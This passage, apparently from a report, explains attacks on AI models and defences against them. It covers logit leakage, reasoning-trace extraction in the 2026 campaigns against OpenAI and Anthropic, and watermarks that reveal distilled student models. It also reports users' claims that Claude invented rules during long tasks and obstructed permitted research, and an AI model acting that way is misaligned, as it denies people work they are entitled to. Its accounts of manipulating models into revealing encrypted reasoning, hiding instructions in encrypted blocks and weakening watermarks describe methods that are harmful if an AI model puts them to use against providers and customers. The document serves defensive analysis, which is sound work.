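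*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) extended the attack to recover the common amount by which all the logits might be shifted, which earlier versions could not recover. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones. In the 32-bit format the paper studied, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32. If a bias pushes two logits close to that point, rounding can decide which token wins, so the winning token reveals how large the logits are. The attacker needs to see only which token the model picked. Once the attacker knows the likely range, recovering two exact logits takes at most 52 queries.

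Chen and Gong tested this on open models running on their own machines, not on a commercial API. They recovered a complete final layer only for a tiny model with 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden width of 64, which took about 1.4 million token choices. As with the older attack, an unknown factor remained. As a simple fix, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. This removed the new leak in their tests and did not change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random biases. It does not stop the older attack, which uses only differences between logits.

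Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, instead tried to conceal the hidden width by adding noise to the logits. Fresh random noise doesn't work well, because a thief can repeat a prompt many times and average the results. They therefore used a secret key to compute the noise from the hidden state, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. Simple versions reduced the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, on a broad multiple-choice test from 57.8% to between 44.8% and 55.3%. Their best version, which stretched the logits before adding noise, withstood every attack they tried and kept accuracy at 56.6%.

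That version also moved, on average, about half of the model's total probability to different tokens. A developer who only wants the most likely answer would hardly notice, but the insurance firm could no longer trust the probabilities it uses to sort claims. OpenAI's restriction does less harm to customers who rely on the probabilities.

### One layer without the rest of the model

A thief who recovers the final layer does not have a working model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that layer has about 131 million parameters (4,096 × 32,000), less than 2% of the total. The other layers turn the text into the hidden state that the final layer needs as input. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations between layers are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although it might help with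 other attacks.

A thief who wants a working copy can learn far more from the model's answers than from one layer, and can train a student model on those answers even if the API returns only text. To make this distillation harder, a provider has to withhold or alter some of the text, such as the reasoning trace.

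## How OpenAI and Anthropic protected hidden reasoning in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic don't show customers the full reasoning traces of their strongest models. In 2026 both companies found distillers trying to recover these traces, and both changed how their APIs handle the traces.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

If a problem takes ten steps and a student model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete all ten correctly about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10). A thief who has only the teacher's final answer can check the student's result but can't show it where it went wrong. With the trace, he can train the student on every step. A trace may also include the teacher's mistakes and how it detected them, which the final answer leaves out.

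OpenAI measured the difference in an internal study, which it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. It trained copies of one student model on different data. The baseline was the final answers, reasoning summaries and use of tools, such as a search engine, that customers normally see. OpenAI tested how much more a student learned from the exact traces. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. They kept an advantage after further training by trial and error, at least when they could spend more computation on each problem. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, though the ten-step example gives reason to expect it.

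Both companies also say they hide traces for safety, because a student model can learn a dangerous skill without the teacher's safeguards. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

### Why customers hold traces they can't read

The simplest way to hide a reasoning trace is to keep it on the provider's machines and return only the answer, perhaps with a summary. This is awkward in long tasks because the model keeps no memory between requests. The customer's software normally resends the whole conversation each time, but it can't include a trace it never received, so a plan the model made while writing its first reply would be missing from the second request.

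OpenAI therefore encrypts the trace and gives it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. This means OpenAI doesn't have to store the trace, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The insurance firm from the earlier examples holds a block of characters it can't read. When the firm sends it back, OpenAI's systems decrypt it, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning.

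A thief who can't break the encryption can still try to make the model repeat the decrypted reasoning. The secrecy of the trace then depends on whether the model refuses and under what conditions the provider's systems decrypt a block.

Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot was trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In September, Anthropic added that Moonshot had saved encrypted traces and then used new sessions to get Claude to turn them back into readable text.

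### The campaign against OpenAI in July

OpenAI described a similar campaign on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It began on 1 July with a small number of requests. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. That averages no more than four requests per user over two days, too few for a per-user limit to catch. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

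OpenAI says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking the company's encryption, getting into a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. In one approach, they took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model recover it in another.

Some or all of the 16,000 requests may have failed to extract any reasoning. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The count therefore indicates the effort behind the campaign but not how much reasoning the operators obtained.

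OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it does not know whether all the operators worked together. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told a reporter that it was withholding further details for security reasons, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's methods makes the claim more plausible, but Anthropic also competes with Moonshot. In July, Moonshot had denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

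OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and stopped people who held another user's encrypted reasoning from recovering its contents. It also began holding back streamed output (text that the API sends while the model is still writing) that might expose reasoning. Some of the traffic had come through other companies' services, and OpenAI worked with those companies to stop the accounts involved. It still had to extend the same protections to copies of its models that partners host.

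Independent researchers had found related weaknesses. Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) identifies them as members of MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the security company Snyk. In early July the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that encrypted reasoning traces still worked outside the conversation and account they came from, and that a provider's weaker model could reveal a stronger one's hidden reasoning.

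The researchers warned that this could also expose private data, since a company might store encrypted traces in an ordinary log file, believing nobody could read them. An attacker could hide malicious instructions inside an encrypted block, where the customer would not see them. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks.

### Where Claude's traces can be used

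Anthropic's first group of defences limits where a trace works. *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the limit on editing earlier context. Claude's API returns each trace with a signature, a code that the API checks when the trace comes back. The check passes only if everything before the trace is unchanged, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages. It therefore fails if a thief moves the trace into a new conversation.

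Legitimate software also edits earlier context. For example, the insurance firm might send Claude a 30-page policy and a question about a broken windscreen, then replace the policy with a summary before the policyholder's next question to save money. This change invalidates Claude's earlier reasoning, and the API either rejects the request or drops the reasoning, depending on the firm's choice. Updating the date in the system prompt or adding a tool midway through the conversation has the same effect. The firm can avoid the problem by adding text only at the end or by using Anthropic's feature for shortening conversations.

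Anthropic enforces this check by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. That gives existing customers time to adapt their software, but a distiller with an older account can avoid the check. Software that edits its history may also work when its developer tests it on an older account, then fail for customers with newer ones.

The second restriction stops older models from reading newer models' traces. Anthropic's older models have weaker protections, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Without the restriction, a thief could give the best model's trace to the model most likely to reveal it. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can read traces from Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. The restriction applies to accounts of any age.

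The restriction causes problems for developers who switch models during a task, for example by sending easy steps to a cheaper one. The cheaper model has to continue without the earlier reasoning, so it may repeat work or abandon the earlier plan. By default, the API drops the traces this model can't read, without notifying the developer or charging for them. The stronger model can read them again if the conversation returns to it.

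With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also tied each trace to the organisation that requested it. A reseller can no longer collect traces through one customer's account and recover them through another's, and someone who steals a company's log files cannot use the traces in their own account. The rule would inconvenience a software agency that starts a long task under its own account and then hands it to a client, because the client could continue the conversation but without Claude's earlier reasoning.

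### Blocking the requests themselves

A distiller may also ask for the reasoning while the model is producing it, instead of moving an old trace. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to check live requests for direct or indirect attempts to extract the reasoning. Unlike the statistical tests on traffic windows, the classifier can act on a single request before the distiller gets an answer.

Two-stage systems commonly run a cheap check on every request and a slower, more careful one on the requests it flags. For example, if the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second clears 19 out of 20 of those, the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. Running the careful check on every request would cost much more and delay every customer.

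Internal and external testers tried to bypass the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic describes the system as roughly as robust as the one that prevents Claude from helping to build biological weapons. The comparison indicates how seriously Anthropic takes the problem, but it is with another of the company's own systems.

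The classifier is most likely to hinder people who have legitimate reasons to ask how Claude reached an answer or decision. A teacher may want Claude to show its working, and a programmer may want to know why Claude deleted a file. Such requests can look like extraction attempts, even if a short explanation would satisfy the person.

### Bans, caps and charges

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. As with stolen keys, the sooner access ends, the less a distiller collects. But faster bans also make it more likely that honest customers are banned by mistake, because an analyst has less time to check whether an account that shares a network address with a distiller belongs to the same group.

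Usage caps limit how often a persistent abuser can retry, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Even a very reliable classifier misses some requests, so a distiller with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. A cap on suspicious accounts could also affect a security researcher who sends many unusual requests to test Claude's safeguards.

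Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, but only where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. For example, if one extraction attempt in 500 succeeds and each attempt costs two cents, a distiller who isn't charged for blocked requests pays $20,000 for a million traces. If Anthropic charges for every attempt, the distiller pays $10 million.

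When Anthropic blocks an honest customer's request by mistake, the customer pays for the request but gets no answer. For most customers the sum would be tiny. At 2,000 requests a day, the insurance firm sends about 60,000 a month. An error rate of 0.1% would block 60 of them and waste $1.20. The firm would care more about the 60 policyholders who got no answer. But a customer whose work regularly triggers the filter could pay much more, and would have reason to expect a refund.

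Anthropic says it has borne some of the cost itself, turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. In February it promised that its safeguards would not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but developers who had to rewrite their software for the new rules may feel that it did not fully keep that promise.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its methods have reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by around 90 to 99%, a 10- to 100-fold reduction.

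Anthropic's summary of the post goes further, saying it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. The token count does not support this, because distillers can also train on ordinary answers. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, it could save the replies even if it never recovered any hidden reasoning. If a distiller stopped collecting traces but collected twice as many answers, its distillation would fall to zero by Anthropic's measure.

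KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured the fall on its own platform and that no independent auditor has checked it. Anthropic can't easily count extraction that it fails to recognise. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic now detects only five million, a fall of 95%. If distillers also extract 20 million tokens a day through a new method that Anthropic hasn't noticed, the true fall is 75%.

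The figure also can't show whether distillers have moved to other providers. If a lab switched from Claude to another company's model in September, Anthropic's result would improve even if the lab distilled as much as before.

Anthropic published the estimate on 12 October, six weeks after it began enforcing the editing check on new accounts and less than three weeks after it began charging for blocked requests, so distillers had had little time to adapt. A large initial fall is still good evidence that the old methods stopped working, and the outside researchers also found that their attacks no longer worked. But they published their paper on 10 August, before Anthropic introduced the editing check, so their result is not a test of the October defences as a whole.

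### One wrong block in a thousand

Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 of every million honest ones. The share of blocked requests that are real extraction attempts depends on how common extraction is, as with the test on traffic windows. The table covers a million requests in total, with an assumed false positive rate of exactly 0.1% and an invented detection rate of 95% for extraction attempts.

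| Extraction attempts in a million requests | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |

Even if a high share of blocks are mistaken, that is tolerable when each block withholds only one answer, which the customer can often get by rephrasing the question. But a single block would be a poor reason to ban an account.

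Wrongful blocks also add up in long tasks. A programming agent might send 200 requests to complete one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of jobs would have at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999^200). In practice, wrongful blocks probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a company that builds tools for examining how AI systems reason might see them every day.

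### OpenAI's tests in November

OpenAI tested its newer defences internally with automated attackers that adapted their approach during the test. The attackers first tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier request. OpenAI reports that their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

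At those rates, a campaign of 16,000 attempts to recover earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one. The testers know about every attempt, including those that a monitoring system would miss, which avoids one weakness of Anthropic's figure. But the test covers only the attacks that OpenAI's own tools could devise, and real distillers may find others. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

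Some of OpenAI's changes resemble Anthropic's. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that the API now drops a model's later reasoning if somebody edits an earlier message. OpenAI also scans the text that a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. It still has to find and ban distillers' accounts, and its weekly enforcement actions during 2026 covered between several thousand and tens of thousands of them.

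### What developers objected to

O'Shei, a software developer, argues that customers should be able to see the reasoning because they pay for the tokens and need to read them to find faults. An agent's reasoning may show that it is about to delete the wrong database. If the developer can't read that reasoning, the agent may run for longer before anybody notices the mistake.

Customers can still read summaries and see which tools an agent used, and they can require a person's approval before it deletes anything. However, a summary may omit the sentence that would have alerted them to a problem. A provider could reduce this risk by checking the hidden traces itself and warning the customer when an agent seems to be ignoring its instructions. But the customer would have to trust the provider's check, and the provider would have to examine the customer's data more closely.

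Other complaints concern a related restriction on using Claude to build competing models. After launching Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic secretly limited Claude's help with some research on language models. It withdrew the measure two days later, on 10 June, and replaced it with one that tells users when it blocks or redirects a request. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, called the secrecy a mistake when he responded in November to users who suspected that Claude was still obstructing long machine-learning projects. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to do so and attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution, because Claude can invent rules during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful.

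A visible block gives distillers information about what the classifier detects, which they can use to adjust their next attempt. But without a notice, an honest user can't tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary error and has no reason to appeal.

*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026) reports a more specific complaint from a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He said he had used an open model to generate training examples, and Claude only to send out the tasks and analyse the results. He also said that Anthropic's systems then ended his sessions and moved him from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Anthropic had not commented, so the cause is uncertain, and the article's headline about mass blocking is based on his account alone. If the switch happened as he described, it would have disrupted his work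 further, because the older Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Opus 5.5.

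## How a watermark in the teacher's text can show up in a student

A distiller can collect a model's answers even if the provider hides its reasoning. If those answers contain a watermark, the provider may later find a trace of it in a student trained on them. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, but the trace can be evidence of it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) measures how strong this trace is. The paper calls it radioactivity because marked training text contaminates the model that learns from it.

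### The green-list watermark

Sander and colleagues mainly used a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the serving layer uses a secret key and the last few tokens, called the watermark window, to pseudo-randomly select a fixed share γ of the vocabulary as the green list. All other tokens are red. The list is always the same for a given key and window, but changing the window produces an unrelated list.

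The serving layer then adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the second token had a probability of about 0.24. If only that token is green and δ is 3, the logits become 2, 4 and 0, and its probability rises to 0.87.

A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this can spoil text where the model has little choice. If γ is 0.25, the correct answer to "2 + 2 =" would be red three times out of four. If green tokens get a bonus instead, the model still writes "4", because a wrong token whose logit is 10 points lower has only about a 0.1% chance of being chosen, even after a bonus of 3.

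To test a text, the provider recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 27% of a student's tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, that is 270 green tokens, where chance would give 250. The standard deviation is 13.7, so z is about 1.5, and a model not trained on the watermarked text would score at least that high about 7% of the time. In 10,000 tokens, there are 2,700 green tokens instead of 2,500, the standard deviation is 43.3, and z is about 4.6. A model not trained on the watermarked text would score that high about once in 500,000 tests. z is larger in the longer sample because the excess of green tokens grows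 in proportion to *T*, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *T*.

The watermark is much stronger in the teacher's own text than in the student's. With Sander and colleagues' settings, about 100 tokens of the teacher's text were enough to give a result that would occur by chance once in a million tests.

### How the student picks up the preference

Suppose an insurance assistant often writes "the damage was", and the next word could equally well be "severe", "serious" or "extensive". The window is the last two words, "damage was", and under the provider's key only "serious" is green after it. The teacher will then write "serious" more often. When a thief trains a student on these answers, training raises the student's probability of "serious" after "damage was". The student learns many small preferences like this without any information about the key.

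The student learns the teacher's preference for green tokens only for windows that occurred in its training text. The green lists for other windows are unrelated, so the student picks green tokens there no more often than chance. Much of the student's writing therefore carries no trace of the watermark, and Sander and colleagues found that running the ordinary watermark test on its output works badly.

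A student also inherits less of the mark when the window is longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token windows but about a billion two-token windows, so each two-token window appears less often in the same amount of training text. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens from each. The typical p-value, the probability that an innocent model would score so high, was about 10^−44 with a one-token window, 10^−10 with two tokens and only 0.04 with four. The mark in the teacher's own text was about equally easy to detect at all three lengths. A provider that wants to detect AI-written text could reasonably choose a four-token window and later find that students hardly inherit the mark.

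### Counting each sequence once

The formula for z treats every token as independent evidence, but models repeat phrases. If a student writes the same phrase 200 times and its last token is green, those 200 green tokens reflect a single chance result. Suppose a student that has copied nothing writes 10,000 tokens, including these repeats, and exactly 25% of the other 9,800 tokens are green. The count is then 2,650 and z is about 3.5, which looks like strong evidence of copying. The provider should therefore score each combination of window and next token only once.

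Prompts can cause a similar error. If a provider's test questions include marked text, even a student that was not trained on marked text may copy green words into its answers. Sander and colleagues therefore exclude windows that already appear in the prompt. Without these exclusions, the average p-value for such students was below 10^−30 when only their answers were available. With them, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

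*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that the test is valid only if the watermark acts token by token. If a provider wrote several versions of an answer and kept the one with the highest share of green tokens, it would be selecting text whose most natural words happened to be green. A model that had never trained on this text but wrote in a similar style would predict the same words and appear contaminated.

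### How much marked text the test needs

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. Sander and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the first Llama generation on these pairs, varying the watermarked share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total amount constant. The green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, δ was 3 and the window was two tokens.

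The paper covers two kinds of access to the student. If the provider has the student's weights, it can feed the teacher's marked text through the student and record the token to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position. This recreates the windows in which the student may have learned a preference. If the provider can only query the student, it has to collect answers and score the windows that are common in the teacher's marked text, which took around 10,000 queries. The results also depended on whether the provider had kept the student's training text.

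| Access to the student | Provider has the training text | Provider does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10^−30 with 1% marked data | p below 10^−5 with 5% marked data |
| Answers only | p below 10^−10 with 1% marked data | p below 10^−5 with 10% marked data |

Sander and colleagues consider the most realistic case to be one where the provider does not know which answers the thief used, because the thief hid behind other customers' accounts. The watermark test becomes stronger when more of the text the provider tests was used in training. With 5% watermarked training data and access to the student's weights, the p-value was about 10^−6 when 0.1% of the tested text had been used in training, 10^−16 when 5% had, and below 10^−30 when 10% had. An access log can therefore strengthen the test. Once an analyst has linked a group of accounts, the provider can test the student on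 the answers those accounts received, if its contracts allowed it to keep those answers, instead of on a sample of all its traffic.

More intensive training left a stronger trace. The p-value was about 10^−21 after one pass through the data and 10^−35 after four. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than adjusting the whole model, weakened the trace, raising the p-value from 10^−32 to 10^−11. A 13-billion-parameter student was about as easy to detect as the 7-billion-parameter one.

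The test is weaker if the provider guesses the wrong subject or language. For a student trained on watermarked English text, the test gave a p-value below 10^−50 in English, but between about 10^−8 and 10^−2 in four other languages.

### What a low p-value proves

A p-value of 10^−5 means that a model which had never learned from text marked with this key would score this high once in 100,000 tests. It does not mean that the suspect has a one-in-100,000 chance of being innocent. A provider that tests 1,000 unrelated models and accuses every one with a p-value below 0.001 should expect to accuse one wrongly. The same problem arises if the provider tries many versions of the test on one suspect and reports only the best result.

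A high p-value doesn't rule out copying either. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the p-value concerns only false alarms, while the chance of missing a watermark depends on how much the model's wording could vary.

Even a correct result shows only that marked text was in the training data, not how it got there. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press offices that use Claude to tidy or translate their press releases may leave Claude's watermark in them. A lab that collects press releases from the web could then train on marked text without sending Claude a request. SenseTime, as described earlier, bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

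The strength of the signal gives some idea of which explanation is right. Suppose a provider has only a student's answers, with no record of its training text, and still gets a p-value below 10^−5. A few stray press releases are then an unlikely cause, because Sander and colleagues needed about 10% marked data for that result. The provider still needs its access log or other evidence to show that a particular lab collected the answers and broke the provider's terms. It also has to rule out forgery, because someone who had worked out part of the watermark could imitate it.

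Detection methods that don't use a watermark are limited. Sander and colleagues also tried membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. It worked only when they had both the student's weights and its exact training text.

### Which watermarks students learn

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained students to write watermarked text. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model themselves and remove any watermarking step in the serving layer, but a model that has learned the watermark produces marked text without that step. The study also found limitations that matter to a provider trying to detect theft. Students lost the watermark when they were trained further on normal text, and they needed many more examples to learn watermarks that change the teacher's text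 very little.

*Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (2023) presents GINSEW, a system designed specifically against extraction. GINSEW divides the vocabulary into two secret groups and shifts probability between them in a hidden wave pattern. The provider then looks for the same wave in a suspect student. In tests on translation and story writing, GINSEW detected students better than earlier watermarks did when thieves tried to remove the mark.

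GINSEW worked less well when the signal was weak or when only a small part of the training data carried it, and detection needed a large set of test questions. It was also designed for a thief who extracts the model only once and never updates the student, which is unrealistic for a company that releases a new model every few months. Sander and colleagues say that its scores don't give reliable p-values and that it falls short when the provider doesn't know the training text.

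### Students trained on reasoning traces

Newer experiments more closely resemble the campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models because they use reasoning traces. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter teacher write solutions to 5,000 mathematical problems. They kept the traces that reached the right answer and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on them. The student's accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, whether or not the traces were watermarked.

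With access to the student's weights and the traces it had learned from, the researchers detected all three watermarks they tried. The strongest result was for their own watermark, TextSeal, with a p-value of about 10^−110.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, studied the harder case in which the provider has the student's answers but does not know its training text. They trained 24 kinds of student, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, and tested up to 50 copies of each. They compared the 2024 test with a new one at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of students each test detected.

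| Watermark window | Test of 2024 | New test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 29% | 79% |
| Two tokens | 12% | 66% |
| Three tokens | 1.3% | 45% |

The new test compares how different texts would change the weights of a small reference model, rather than counting green tokens. The provider has the teacher write answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys never used for customers. For each set of answers, it calculates how the reference model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. It does the same for the suspect's answers, and removes the changes that text from ordinary, unmarked models would also cause. Then it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If the suspect is innocent, the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so first place has a p-value of 0.001.

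Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn mathematics, so a thief gains little from those misses. With a three-token window and a false positive rate of 1%, the test's detection rate exceeded 90% once three quarters of the training data was marked. But it performed no better than chance when 10% or less was marked, and a lab that mixes Claude's answers with those of several other teachers could easily keep the marked share below 10%.

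In the 2024 experiments, marking 10% of the training data was enough for a p-value below 10^−5. The newer students probably picked up less of the watermark because each learned from 1,900 traces instead of 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

The provider also has to guess what the thief wanted the student to learn. With the same false positive rate and window, the new test detected 83% of students when the questions came from the mathematical collection on which they had been trained. It detected 10% with simpler school mathematics, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general conversation. Access logs can also help by showing which subjects a suspicious group of accounts asked about.

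Researchers at Meta wrote both 2026 papers and took part in the 2024 one, so the results still need independent confirmation. Even the largest student was small compared with leading commercial models. If a lab publishes its student's weights, the provider can use the stronger test, which makes its task much easier.

A watermark in the visible answers may not help if the thief trains a student mostly on stolen reasoning, because little of the training text would carry the mark. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) proposes a system that marks only the final answer, to avoid disturbing the model's reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead marks the reasoning traces by rewriting them. It requires that the provider can detect the mark reliably with few false alarms, and that neither the teacher nor the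 student becomes less accurate.

Some watermarks are habits in conversation that don't depend on word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) gives a 70-billion-parameter teacher such a habit and tests whether students from three other model families pick it up. By one measure, a student showed the habit in 32.0% of answers, compared with 17.8% for its teacher, so how often a student shows such a habit is a poor guide to how much it copied.

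A watermark can even reach a student trained only on the teacher's grades, not its text. DeepSeek's accounts requested grades of this kind from Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) marks the grades by giving slightly higher scores to certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. Students trained on these scores came to favour the same ones.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of giving a bonus to green tokens. The model first draws several candidates for the next token according to their normal probabilities. In each round, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1, determined by a secret key and the preceding tokens. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are decided at random.

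For example, a model continuing "The weather today was cold and" might draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "cloudy". If the first key gives "grey" and "cloudy" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" beats "overcast" in the first match. The second match, between "grey" and "cloudy", is a tie, which "cloudy" might win by chance. If the second key gives "cloudy" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "cloudy" wins the final and the model writes it. To test a text, the provider averages the zeros and ones that the keys give its tokens. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

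Some watermarks are called distortion-free because every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider normally keeps one set of keys for some time, and under those keys the watermark always favours the same continuations after the same few words. A student can learn these preferences just as it learns a preference for green tokens.

There is public evidence that SynthID-Text can survive distillation, although it comes from open models and not from Gemini's answers. SynthID-Text was one of the three watermarks that Sander, Chang and colleagues detected in their student. In Chang and colleagues' harder test, with a three-token window and a false positive rate of 1%, the new method detected 96% of students trained on text with this watermark, compared with 8% for the 2024 method.

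Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026 carry marks from the start. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its explanation does not mention distillation. A student's inheritance of the watermark depends heavily on the length of the window, which Anthropic has not published. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Desyatirikov ran a copy of SynthID-Text for comparison, using a window of four tokens, one more than the longest in Chang and colleagues' tests.

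Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs relied on its access logs. It had not yet introduced its text watermark in February, so answers collected by then could not have passed a watermark on to a student. OpenAI withheld its technical evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of evidence it was.

If a provider based an accusation on a watermark, the accused lab would have trouble checking the claim. Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key, using a published method that failed in all ten of its initial configurations on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A court would probably need a neutral expert with access to the provider's detector, like the auditor suggested earlier for access logs.

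### Text quality and code

A larger bonus makes the green-list watermark easier to find but pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiment, this had little effect on the students' scores. Their average on four tests was 15.8% after training on unmarked text and 15.7% after training on fully marked text. On the programming test alone, the score fell from 12.8% to 9.8%, but that test has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to about five problems.

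Distortion-free watermarks should affect customers less. Google served marked answers to some of Gemini's users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic says its tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. For the TextSeal paper, people compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages and noticed no difference in quality.

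Some effects of a watermark may not be visible in a single answer. In the same multilingual test, the model used an average of 240 reasoning tokens with TextSeal and 207 without it, an increase of 16%. Sander, Chang and colleagues attribute this to chance, but customers who pay for reasoning tokens have reason to want a larger test. TextSeal can also make repeated answers to one prompt more alike, which matters to a customer who wants ten different slogans.

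A watermark works only where the model has a choice of tokens. This choice is usually measured by entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. Code often has low entropy because changing one symbol may break a program. Anthropic says that code usually carries less of its watermark than other text, and that the mark can survive in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

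*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes SWEET, a green-list watermark that skips low-entropy tokens both when adding the watermark and when testing for it. This helps keep the watermark from damaging the code and removes uninformative tokens from the count. But short, exact programs leave few tokens to watermark, so a student trained on them may pick up very little of it. This is unfortunate for providers because programming is one of the abilities that distillers want most.

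A thief can also reduce the entropy himself if the API lets him set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. When Chang and colleagues lowered the teacher's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, the new test's detection rate fell from 99% to 51%, measured with a three-token window at a 1% false positive rate. Lowering the temperature also makes the thief's training examples less varied. A provider could stop customers from changing the temperature, but many developers use low settings to get consistent answers.

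### Changing the watermark key

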